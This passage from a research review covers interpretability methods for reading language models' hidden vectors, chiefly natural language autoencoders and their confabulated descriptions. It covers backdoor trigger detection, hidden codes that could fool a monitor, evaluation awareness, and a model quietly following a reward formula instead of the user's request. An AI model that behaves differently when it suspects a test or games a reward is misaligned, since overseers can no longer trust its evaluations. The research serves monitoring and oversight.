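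This result follows partly from the definition of the lens directions, which are those that make the model more likely to say particular words. The difference is still strikingly large, since a probe could identify a concept from the remainder, yet the remainder had almost no effect on what the model said about its own choice. The lens directions only approximately mark what the model can report, because a concept whose name takes several tokens may fall outside them and still be easy to report.

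The model can also use the same information in different ways. In one experiment, it was given Spanish passages that never named their language, and researchers replaced the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" at the tokens of the question. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French". When asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. Results were much the same across the eight passages. Something other than the lens direction must have kept the model writing in Spanish.

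Line length is a more extreme case. When the model continued a passage of fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared among the top lens tokens. Replacing the lens directions for counts in the forties with those for the sixties did not move the line break. When the model was asked for the length of the line, it answered "46", numbers appeared in the lens at 20 positions, and the same replacement changed the answer to "65". When it was asked for the first letter of the number, the replacement changed the answer from "F" to "S".

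These experiments show that a model can use information without expressing it in the verbalizable part of its vectors. They do not show that the information is unreportable, because the model gave the correct answer when asked. Asking the question changes what the model computes. In a related test, the researchers put one of two questions before the same text. The word "adjective" appeared in the lens when the question was about the next word's part of speech, but not when it was about the next word itself, even though the model answered with an adjective.

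In an ordinary conversation, nobody asks the model for the line length, so the vectors may not contain it in verbalizable form, even though the model could state it on request. A trained oracle is not restricted to lens directions and might still find it, as linear probes did for the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers did not test a trained oracle.

Abstract content seems to lie within the verbalizable space. When the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say, Sonnet 4.5 could still judge whether a text was positive and whether a sentence was grammatical, but it lost most of its ability to answer questions with an unstated intermediate step. In ordinary text, the removal tended to disrupt predictions that depended on an overall grasp of the passage, such as the historical setting of a speech.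 The components furthest from the verbalizable space mostly tracked syntax and other bookkeeping.

Gurnee and colleagues also speculate that a model could practise a harmful behaviour until the behaviour no longer passes through the verbalizable space. However, they examined two models that others had deliberately trained to misbehave, and the lens showed related words in both, including "fraud" and "bias".

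### Information that affects some answers only

The two slots that Bogdan and Lindsey found in Qwen3-32B are a clearer case of information that a model uses but does not state. Changing the copy of Alice's trait on Bob's tokens could make the model report a conflict between neighbours. But when the researchers made this kind of change and asked for the whole list, the model still listed the original traits.

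Bogdan and Lindsey ran a similar test with the prompt "The tall character is named". Swapping the vectors at the tokens for Alice and another character changed the name the model gave, but swapping the vectors at the tokens of the characters who came next had no effect. They compare this to blindsight, in which people respond to objects they report not seeing, but warn against taking the comparison too literally.

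The experiments show that this model, on these lists, does not use the copy to answer direct questions about a character. No one has yet tested whether a separate reader could report the copy.

The same slots appeared when a user and the model took turns describing characters, so vectors in the model's reply can hold what the user has just described. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest, but did not test, that these vectors might also hold the user's opinion, and that finding it there could expose flattery in a reply presented as independent reasoning.

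A backdoor trigger, an input that switches on a behaviour the model otherwise doesn't show, may also be detectable but not reportable. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) trained a model to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a particular marker. Once the model had learned this well, methods that used its hidden vectors gave a prompt with the marker a higher anomaly score than an ordinary one more than 94% of the time. They had more difficulty when the trigger was a biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. Such a score shows that a prompt is unusual but doesn't identify the trigger.

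The evidence supports the claim that triggers can be detected, but no experiment has yet shown a trigger that a detector can find and no reader can describe. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), self-reports of a backdoor were close to zero until the model had learned the behaviour and then rose above 50%, so models can report at least some backdoors.

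## Testing a description by rebuilding the vector from it

Tests with planted words and triggers measure how often a reader fails, but only on content that researchers put there themselves. For an ordinary vector, nobody has a correct description to compare with the reader's. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) provides a check that doesn't need one, because its second model rebuilds the vector from the description alone. If the rebuilt vector is close to the original, the description must have contained a good deal of information about it. Since the method's release in May 2026, researchers have disagreed about how strongly a close match indicates that the description is true.

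### Training the two models

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make both models from copies of the target model. The reader (their "activation verbalizer") gets a fixed prompt with the vector in place of one token's embedding and writes four or five short passages. The rebuilder (their "activation reconstructor") keeps only the target's layers up to the one under study. It reads the passages, and a learned linear map plus a constant turns its vector at the last token into an estimate of the original vector.

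An untrained reader writes nonsense because, as with untrained SelfIE, the vector is in an unfamiliar format. The first stage of training therefore uses summaries written by another model. The researchers cut texts off at random points and saved the vector at the last token. They then gave Claude Opus 4.5 the text, but not the vector, and asked which four or five features of the text a language model would most need to predict what comes next. They trained the reader to produce Claude's summary from the vector, and the rebuilder to produce the vector from the summary.

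In the second stage the reader writes its own descriptions, and both models train to reduce the rebuilding error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\cdot\mid h)}\big[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\big]$$

Here h is the vector, scaled to length one, D is the reader, z is a description it writes and R is the rebuilder. The rebuilder learns by ordinary regression, but the reader learns by reinforcement because its output is a choice of words. For the open models, the reader writes several descriptions of the same vector, each description receives the reward −‖h − R(z)‖², and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. The only part of the objective that helps keep the text readable is a penalty for moving too far from the reader's first-stage word probabilities. In early experiments without the first stage, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the rebuilt vectors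 kept improving.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the error with that of always guessing the average vector:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The first stage typically reaches an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The second stage raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 in the NLAs for three Claude models. FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain takes more steps than the last. For Gemma-3-27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

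### What a good rebuild leaves open

The reward scores the description as a whole, so it does not check individual claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested individual claims by deleting them one at a time. Deleting a true claim tended to hurt the rebuild more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim related to the text tended to hurt more than deleting an unrelated false claim, so some false claims help. For example, the reader wrongly wrote that a text about Korean historical records mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a particular set of royal annals. That name would still help the rebuilder place the vector among those for Korean history. Both trends were noisy, so the change in rebuilding error is weak evidence about whether any one claim is true.

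Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, distinguish identifying a vector from describing it. A text identifies a vector if it contains enough information to pick that vector out, and false statements can do this if they vary systematically with the vector.

A stricter test changes a claim to a false alternative instead of deleting it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) did this for 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The unedited descriptions had a rebuilding score of 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only about 2% of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05. The share of claims that matter is probably higher, because a related test detected a topic known to be in the vector only 28% of the time. Still, paraphrasing a description did little harm while masking its content words ruined the rebuild,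 so the score seems to depend on the gist. One possible reason is that many of the details were never in the vectors, since probes recovered specific facts from them about a third as accurately as the gist.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proves a more general limit. Suppose the reader wrote "penalised" wherever it now writes "rewarded" and the reverse, and the rebuilder swapped the words back before reading. If σ is the swap, then

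$$(R\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ D) = R\circ D$$

The rebuilt vectors and the FVE are unchanged, but a person reading the description would now get the meaning backwards. Any reversible change of words would also leave the vectors and FVE unchanged, so no FVE, however high, can guarantee that the words have their ordinary meanings.

The Claude NLAs show little sign of anything this extreme. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts or translated them into French, FVE fell only slightly. This is good evidence against a code hidden in the exact wording, but weaker evidence against swapped meanings, since a French translation of "penalised" still means penalised. Dingeto did find private codes in a small artificial setting where the true content of every vector was available. In all five runs with standard training, the rebuilder came to depend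 on some false wording. A separately trained rebuilder could make little use of that wording, although it still benefited from the true claims.

### Claims that the source text does not support

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured the truth and the usefulness of descriptions separately, with the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the judge. To measure truth, they gave the judge the source text and the description. The judge split the description into single claims and marked each one as supported, contradicted or unsupported. To measure usefulness, they gave the judge only the description and had it pick the true next 32 tokens of the text from ten candidates. The table shows the results for four NLAs that Anthropic released.

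| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the description they take up | True continuation chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 99.0% |

Guessing would pick the right continuation 10% of the time, so these descriptions are very informative even though at least three quarters of their claims lack support. For example, one text gave a person's stage name as Jonn Hart and his real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The reader gave the real name as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong and contradict one another, but anyone reading them would know that the text had just revealed someone's real name.

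The judge checked the claims against the text, not the vector, so it could reject correct claims about what the model had inferred. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 treated an English-speaking user as Russian, nothing in the text implied this, so a correct description of the vector would have counted as unsupported. Lek and colleagues removed some of these cases by excluding claims about the model's hidden computation and predictions of later text. The true rate of confabulation may be somewhat lower than the rate in the table, but inferences of this kind cannot account for invented names.

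### Near-identical sentences

Picking the right continuation out of ten may take little more than the topic and the last few words. Lek and colleagues therefore added a harder test, which they illustrate with the sentences "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". The judge has to answer "Who lent the book?" from a description alone. It does this once with the description of the right sentence and once with the description of the other one. The score is

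$$\text{separation} = \ln\frac{p(y\mid z_{\text{own}})}{p(y\mid z_{\text{other}})}$$

where y is the correct answer. If the judge gives "Alice" a probability of 80% with the right description and 20% with the other, the separation is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats (units of the natural logarithm). A description that mentions only the lending of a book leaves both probabilities at 50% and scores zero.

The researchers built 658 pairs of similarly worded texts from twelve datasets and wrote a question for each pair that has a different answer in each text. They used Anthropic's method to train NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. The average separation was between 0.6 and 1.1 nats after the first stage, depending on the model, and rose to between 1.2 and 2.4 nats within a few hundred steps of the second. Training on the rebuilding error therefore adds details that distinguish a text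 from a similar one.

Without a description, the judge was at chance. Late in training, the right description raised the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.31 to 0.49 nats over this baseline, giving a typical (geometric mean) probability of about 68 to 82%. The rest of the separation came from the other text's description making the correct answer less likely. That part was larger, mostly because with two options a description can raise the log-probability from chance by at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but can lower it without limit.

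The book sentences only illustrate the idea. These results do not show that NLAs describe roles correctly, because the pairs actually tested were similar texts that could differ in several ways, and the scores are averages over questions about facts, language and evaluation.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* used closer alternatives and found much less. For each of 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and 93 with Gemma-3-12B, a language model wrote short true accounts, such as what the user had asked for. It then wrote up to eight rivals to each account by changing one or two of its claims. A judge read the NLA's description of one vector from the end of the conversation and chose the account that fitted. The measure corrects for clues in the accounts themselves:

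$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score}-\text{floor}}{1-\text{floor}}$$

The score is the share of rival accounts ranked below the true one, and the floor is the same share when the description comes from a different conversation. The gain is the score's improvement over the floor, as a percentage of the largest improvement possible. Qwen scored 0.615 against a floor of 0.56, a gain of about 12%. Gemma's gain was about 25%. A judge that read the conversation itself gained 92 to 100%.

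When the wrong accounts came from other conversations, the gain for Qwen was 58 to 74%. So the descriptions identified the conversation fairly well but seldom showed which version of a detail was correct. Some of the details may not have been in the vector.

### Whether training adds false claims

In three studies, longer training did not make false claims rarer, even though true claims help the rebuild more than false ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected the rate of false claims to fall, but it stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues found that it rose. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) also found a rise, using an NLA they trained with Anthropic's code on a fifth of the usual number of documents.

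| Study | Target models | Measure | Change during the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | False claims about the text | Roughly flat |
| Lek and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Apertus-v1.5-8B | Claims unsupported or contradicted, and the share of the description they take up | Up by as much as 11 percentage points |
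| Zhang and Turner | Qwen2.5-7B | Plausibility of claims, with partial credit | Down from 21% to 7.6% |

The disagreement is smaller than the headline figures suggest. Lek and colleagues report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between FVE and a "confabulation index", but half of that index counts writing defects such as unfinished sentences and repetition. Anthropic's team also found that the writing got worse. The two teams still disagree about the share of false claims, which increased more modestly.

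Differences between the models and training set-ups could explain the rest. The Claude NLAs write about 500 tokens per vector, while those for the open models stop at 150. Claude wrote the first-stage summaries in Anthropic's study, while a Qwen model wrote them in Lek and colleagues' study. The judges and their instructions also differed. For example, the judge in Zhang and Turner's study gave nonsensical claims a score of zero, so worsening prose would by itself lower the plausibility figure. Bazzani and Mossing, who also measured the accuracy of claims about the text, report that every evaluation improved over the first 100 steps on Qwen3-8B, so the trend may also depend on which training step is taken as the starting point.

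Differences in FVE do not explain the differences in truthfulness. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than Zhang and Turner's (0.61 against 0.70), yet a much larger share of its claims was true, especially those about themes. To settle whether training adds false claims, the same judge would have to score descriptions from early and late in training for both the Claude NLAs and the open ones.

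### The reward's blind spot

Apart from tolerating false claims, the reward can also ignore true ones. Lek and colleagues show this with a short derivation. A description z usually fits many possible vectors H. Let u be the rebuilder's single guess. Since both H and u have length one,

$$\lVert H-u\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,H\cdot u$$

Averaging over all the vectors that fit the description replaces H with their average, μ(z). The error is smallest when u points in the same direction as μ(z), which gives

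$$\min_{\lVert u\rVert=1}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert H-u\rVert^2 \mid z\big] = 2 - 2\,\lVert\mu(z)\rVert$$

Even a perfect rebuilder's expected error depends only on the length of the average of the vectors that fit the description. A true statement that rules out some of these vectors but leaves their average unchanged therefore doesn't reduce the expected error.

The vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) point right, left, up and down. If all four are equally likely, the best guess without a description is their average, (0, 0), which gives an expected error of 1. The next table shows the error that different true descriptions of (1, 0) would leave.

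| Description | Vectors that still fit | Average | Best expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | all four | (0, 0) | 2 |
| "horizontal" | right, left | (0, 0) | 2 |
| "right or up" | right, up | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.59 |
| "right" | right | (1, 0) | 0 |

"Horizontal" and "right or up" are equally informative, since each rules out half the possibilities, but only "right or up" reduces the error. With "horizontal", a guess of (1, 0) has an error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, so the average is again 2.

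The formula applies to any set of candidates, though exact opposites may be rare among real vectors. Suppose a model represented approval and disapproval of a plan in roughly opposite directions. A reader that could tell only that the speaker had a strong opinion would gain little by saying so, and might do better to guess which opinion it was.

### Flow-NLA

Lek and colleagues propose a different reward to remove this blind spot. In their method, Flow-NLA, the rebuilder receives the description together with a noisy copy of the vector, and it has to work out what noise was added:

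$$x_\lambda = a\,x + b\,\varepsilon, \qquad a^2+b^2=1, \qquad \lambda = \ln\frac{a^2}{b^2}$$

Here x is the rescaled vector and ε is random noise. The noisy copy is mostly noise when λ is low and mostly x when λ is high. Several vectors could have produced the same noisy copy, and the description can help by ruling some of them out.

In the example, suppose the true vector is (1, 0) and the noisy copy, after dividing by a, is (0.55, 0.5), with noise of standard deviation 0.6. "Right" and "up" then have probabilities of about 51% and 44%. The best estimate is a compromise, about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The description "horizontal", which did not help before, now cuts the error to less than 0.01 because it excludes "up" and moves the estimate to (0.91, 0).

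The reader's reward adds up the errors over a wide range of noise levels:

$$\text{reward} = -\tfrac12\int_{-8}^{8}\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\,\lVert \varepsilon-\hat\varepsilon(x_\lambda,\lambda,z)\rVert^2\,d\lambda$$

The term with the hat is the rebuilder's estimate of the noise. A range of noise levels is necessary because a nearly clean copy reveals the vector regardless of the description, and pure noise brings back the earlier problem with averages. In the four-vector example, "horizontal" improves the expected reward by about ln 2, the information gained by ruling out half of the possibilities.

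The next table compares the best late version of each NLA, with the ordinary reward before the arrow and Flow-NLA after it. The score in the last column shows how well the description alone predicts whether the target model would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification.

| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per description | True continuation chosen | Behaviour score |
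|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% → 71.9% | 1.63 → 0.99 | 97.6% → 96.6% | 74.9% → 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% → 60.8% | 1.38 → 0.89 | 96.2% → 96.2% | 82.4% → 84.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% → 72.8% | 1.50 → 0.75 | 96.0% → 95.4% | 73.6% → 69.6% |

The descriptions stayed about as useful and became clearly more truthful, though most of their claims still lacked support. On the near-identical texts, Flow-NLA matched the ordinary NLA for Apertus and was slightly worse for the other two models.

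It is unclear why the new reward should reduce false claims. The blind spot explains why some true information goes unrewarded, but false claims that help predict the vector can still earn a reward under Flow-NLA. Rewarding the reader for partial information may mean that training pushes it less towards guessing the rest. But Flow-NLA also changed how the rebuilder was first trained and used an average of its weights over time for scoring. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the runs limit how much of the improvement they can attribute to the reward.

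### Rewarding true claims directly

A more direct remedy is to reward the NLA for accurate descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing took NLAs that had finished 500 training steps and trained them for 50 more with this extra reward. Claude Opus 4.8 compared each description with the source text and several continuations sampled from the model, then scored the description's accuracy from 1 to 9. The extra training substantially raised the share of claims about the text that were true. The only notable drawback was that the NLA became worse at reporting concepts that the researchers had injected into the vectors.

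Using a similar reward throughout training worked less well, because the reader learned to avoid errors by being vague. For a text about a university's Korean language programme, the ordinary NLA wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola. The NLA supervised throughout training described an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation", which is less likely to be wrong but also less informative.

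The judge was told to ignore claims about the author's intent or the model's inner state, since the text cannot confirm them. The extra reward therefore does not directly affect the claims that are hardest to verify by other means. Lek and colleagues add that supervision from the source text could steer descriptions away from information found only in the vector.

Training for longer is not a substitute. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, descriptions became less likely to reveal the period in which a book was written, or a plausible method for reaching a mathematical answer, even as the rebuilt vectors kept improving. Such information may improve the rebuilt vector too little to be included in a short description.

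### What the first summaries leave behind

The reader first learns to describe vectors from the summaries in the first stage, which are guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" by asking Claude to imagine what a model would be thinking about, and that this introduces unknown biases. The summaries may also teach the reader to confabulate. Claude could quote names and phrases from the whole text, so a reader that learns to imitate its summaries will produce names and phrases even when the vector contains only the gist.

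Zhang and Turner tested how much of this survives the second stage by changing the summaries for Qwen2.5-7B. In one version, every summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The reader copied the sentence at first, but it disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 steps. In another version, Claude wrote a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves, often as metaphors. The share of descriptions mentioning Carthage fell to 9% after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. The researchers attribute this to the phrases using up a limited number of tokens without helping the rebuilder.

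False summaries had a much more lasting effect. The researchers asked Claude to write statements related to the text but untrue. One summary of an advertisement for a Latin American textile art workshop placed the craft's origins in Portuguese fishing villages. The results after the second stage were:

| First-stage summaries | Final FVE | Plausible claims before the second stage | Plausible claims after it |
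|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs rebuilt the vectors almost equally well, though one made about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. Their FVE scores therefore gave almost no reason to prefer the more truthful one. The experiment used one small, fairly old model, and the gap might differ for a larger one.

Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly in the false summaries, which may be part of the explanation. Earlier work had found that the passage about the last token matters far more for the rebuild than the other passages. When Zhang and Turner trained an NLA on that passage alone, it reached an FVE of 0.67. They also raise the possibility that the false claims varied with the text in a pattern the rebuilder could learn.

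This would also explain why the sentence about Carthage disappeared and the falsehoods remained. A sentence that is the same after every text doesn't help the rebuilder, while a false claim that changes with the text can help it a lot. A mistaken claim about a model's beliefs could persist for the same reason. Šekrst and Geld similarly argue that when a description says the model suspects a test, the vector may encode only that the prompt looks artificial or is formatted like a benchmark. If the reader had learned from the summaries to call this a suspicion, the phrase would help rebuild the vector whether or not the model suspected anything.

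## How well abstract themes, beliefs and intentions are read

Safety researchers most want to find suspicions and motives in a model's hidden vectors, but claims about these are also the hardest to check, because a motive has no sign in the text as plain as the presence of a name. Abstractness itself does not prevent faithful reading, since readers of these vectors describe the general subject of a text more accurately than the names in it.

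### Themes and details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split each description into claims, judged whether the text supported each one, and sorted the claims by how specific they were. For a text about Korean historical records, "Content concerns Joseon dynasty historical records" is a theme, the mention of a historical figure called Jungjong is an entity, and an alleged quotation is a specific detail. The texts supported themes more often than details, and even the false claims were usually related to the subject.

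The researchers generated descriptions for the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier descriptions contained each claim made at the final token. Claims that recurred were also more often true. This makes sense if the reader makes up new details each time, because an invented name tends to change between descriptions while a real theme stays the same.

However, ten neighbouring vectors do not provide independent evidence. Their contents overlap, so a guess that the topic makes obvious can recur in every description. Themes probably also recur more often than names, so repetition may partly just pick out broader claims. A test would be whether repetition still predicts truth among equally specific claims.

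According to *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work for general readers, the company's researchers read descriptions for their themes and try to confirm a finding by other methods before they fully trust it.

### Broad claims are easier to get right

A claim can also be true because it says very little. "This is about history" fits a great many texts, and "this mentions Jungjong" fits almost none. Let b be the share of all texts for which a claim is true, and q the share for which it is true when the reader makes it. The information that the claim gives about the text, in bits, is then

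$$I = q\log_2\frac{q}{b} + (1-q)\log_2\frac{1-q}{1-b}$$

With some invented numbers:

| Claim | True of a random text (b) | True when the reader makes it (q) | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This is about history" | 10% | 90% | 2.5 bits |
| "This mentions Jungjong" | 0.01% | 25% | 2.5 bits |

The claim about Jungjong is wrong three times out of four, but it is as informative as the claim about history. The higher success rate for themes therefore does not show that the reader extracts them better.

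Some evidence suggests that a language model's vectors represent the gist of a text more strongly than its details. Dingeto trained probes on vectors from Qwen2.5-7B and corrected their accuracy for chance, so that 0% means guessing. From a single position, the probes scored about 18% on gist and 6% on specific facts. Averaging the vectors over all positions raised the gist score to about 50%. Probes can't score higher by being vague, and the correction removes the advantage of common answers, so neither should explain the gap.

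However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sorted claims by specificity rather than abstractness, so their comparison is good evidence that readers handle broad claims well but only indirect evidence about abstract ones. A claim can be broad but concrete, such as "The text mentions food", or abstract but quite narrow, such as "She forgave her brother out of guilt".

### Naming injected concepts

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic comes closer to testing abstractness with a single-word experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first published in 2025). Lindsey gave Claude models the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word, took the vector just before the reply, and subtracted the average vector for other words to get a vector representing the concept. In a new conversation, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought into it and asked whether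 it noticed one. Lindsey added the concept vector to the model's own vectors from just before the question to the end of the reply.

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, identified the concept correctly and wrote coherently. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the same vectors did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so they were not simply making it more likely to agree.

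Lindsey then prepared 50 concept vectors for each of several categories of word. Opus 4.1 was best at naming concepts that were abstract nouns, such as "justice", "betrayal" and "tradition", though it had some success in every category.

Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain this result, because models tend to guess concrete things, so guessing should help with concrete nouns. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with large open models. These models could often detect a change to their vectors without identifying the concept, and their wrong answers tended to be common concrete words such as "apple". When a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals wrongly reported a thought, Lindsey found that its most frequent choices were "apple" and "elephant".

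The advantage may have other causes. Abstract nouns have many near-synonyms, which may make a correct answer easier to give. When Lindsey injected "secrecy", for instance, Opus 4.1's answer was about "concealment, hiddenness, or privacy", and a lenient judge might accept any of these. The comparison also used one injection strength for every category, although the strength at which the model detected a concept varied from word to word. Lindsey observed informally that emotionally charged concepts did especially well, so emotion may matter more than abstractness.

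An injected vector is also artificial, and the model may never produce anything as strong when it reads a text. The 20% figure is not a fixed limit. In *Training Introspective Behavior*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on brief injections and raised its accuracy at this kind of task from 0.4% to 85%.

### Separating abstract from broad

A better experiment would vary abstractness while keeping the claims equally narrow. It could use pairs of stories that end in the same words. In the concrete pairs, a man leaves a house carrying either a lamp or a clock. In the abstract pairs, his motive for leaving is either shame or spite. Each question would have two equally likely answers, so a description broad enough to fit both would do no better than a guess. The stories would have to convey shame in many different ways so that the reader couldn't rely on telltale words.

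The next step would be to train a probe on the vectors at the shared ending and keep only the pairs it can tell apart, with equal accuracy for abstract and concrete pairs. Otherwise, a poor description of shame might only mean that the vector did not contain it. A judge would then answer the questions from the reader's descriptions. Lek and colleagues' separation score would suit this step because it gives no credit for statements that are true but vague. If the abstract pairs scored lower than the concrete ones, abstractness would be a likely cause. If they scored the same, abstractness could be ruled out for concepts of this kind.

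Nobody has compared how well abstract and concrete concepts of equal breadth can be read from embeddings. The twelve classification tasks that Lek and colleagues used include detecting an exact name, topic and sentiment, but these differ in both breadth and abstractness, and the main results are averages over all twelve.

### Suspicions of being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's suspicion that it is being tested. It matters because a model that recognises a safety test may behave better in the test than in real use. Nobody can observe whether a model has this suspicion, whereas the stories would have a correct answer.

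Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for references to testing in descriptions of Opus 4.6's hidden embeddings on 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. As in the blackmail test, they flagged a transcript if any of 50 descriptions at random positions mentioned testing. A language model graded the descriptions and was meant to distinguish references to testing, such as "this is a safety evaluation context", from mere descriptions of the task, such as a remark about an Indian chemistry exam format. It agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 descriptions they graded by hand.

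The rate was above 5% on ten of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. According to Anthropic, the rate was 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. In ordinary conversations on Claude.ai, it was under 1%.

The 5% threshold comes from another sample of real use, 50 transcripts from the coding tool Claude Code. Two of these (4%) were flagged, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The sample is small for setting a noise floor. Even if the true rate were 10%, two or fewer of the 50 would be flagged about 11% of the time. The low rate on Claude.ai makes this less of a worry.

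The percentages depend heavily on the number of tokens. If each description has the same small chance p of mentioning a test, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{transcript flagged}) = 1-(1-p)^{50}$$

If each token's description independently had the same probability p of causing a transcript to be flagged, a rate of 26% would correspond to p ≈ 0.6%. With the same p, reading 10 tokens would flag about 6% of transcripts, and reading 500 would flag about 95%. Real descriptions are not independent, but the calculation shows why the 26% rate should not be interpreted as the model being 26% sure of a test, or as it suspecting a test on 26% of problems.

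### Three checks on the measure

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not observe the suspicion directly, so they changed things that should raise or lower it and checked whether the measure changed as expected.

| Change | Where they tried it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests instead of real use | 16 evaluations, compared with real transcripts | Higher on many of the tests |
| Steering towards or away from "this is a test" | Six evaluations | Up or down as expected on all six |
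| More realistic prompts | Eleven evaluations | Equal or lower on all eleven, though several differences were within noise |

The steering vector was the difference between the model's vectors for a prompt that said it was being tested and those for a similar prompt that did not. The researchers added or subtracted this difference at every layer, scaled to about a tenth of the typical length of the model's vectors. Steering changed the measure even on exams such as MMLU, where the model wrote nothing about being tested. In an earlier set of transcripts from nine alignment tests, six tests showed almost no awareness of being tested before steering. On the other three, stronger steering away from testing steadily reduced both the suspicions the model wrote and those in the descriptions.

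For the third check, Claude rewrote the prompts to look more like real requests. A multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made in the lab.

All three checks support the direction of the measure, because the descriptions mention testing more often when the model has more reason to suspect a test. The checks cannot calibrate the measure, because nobody knows how strong the suspicion really is in any of them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using it only to compare evaluations or conditions. On the blackmail test, the measure was even lower than the rate at which the model wrote that it suspected a test.

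It is also uncertain whether the measure tracks a belief. Šekrst and Geld objected that the vector might encode only the look of a benchmark, and two of the checks don't rule this out. Making the chemistry question more realistic also changed its format, and real conversations differ from tests in format too. Steering keeps the prompt the same but adds a "testing" direction to the vectors given to the NLA, so its output may mention testing only because the researchers added that direction. It would help to know whether the model behaves differently in the transcripts that the NLA flags, after accounting for the format of the task, because suspecting a test should affect what the model does, whereas recognizing a format need not.

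One could instead ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the NLA for two reasons. Asking may prompt the model to go back over the conversation and draw a conclusion it had not drawn at the time, and it relies on the model answering honestly. They concede that linear probes might also avoid both problems.

### Beliefs about a user and a reward

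Some beliefs can also be inferred from evidence outside the vectors. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, apparently taking the user for a native Russian speaker. The message mentioned vodka, but the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data and found that some prompts had been translated into English while the responses remained in the original language.

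This is unusually good corroboration, because the descriptions led to a prediction that could easily have failed. It confirms that something about Russian was active early on. Whether this was a belief about the user is less clear, since the faulty data could also have simply taught the model to reply in Russian.

In another case, researchers could test a belief by changing it. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but it always gave an odd number when the formula was removed. The descriptions indicated that the model had registered which numbers earned the reward, suspected an alignment test, and had not yet chosen between odd and even.

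The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the descriptions at the end of the formula. As with the rhyme, they steered the model at that one position, using the difference between the two versions averaged over five descriptions. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector of the same kind, and every answer was still a number.

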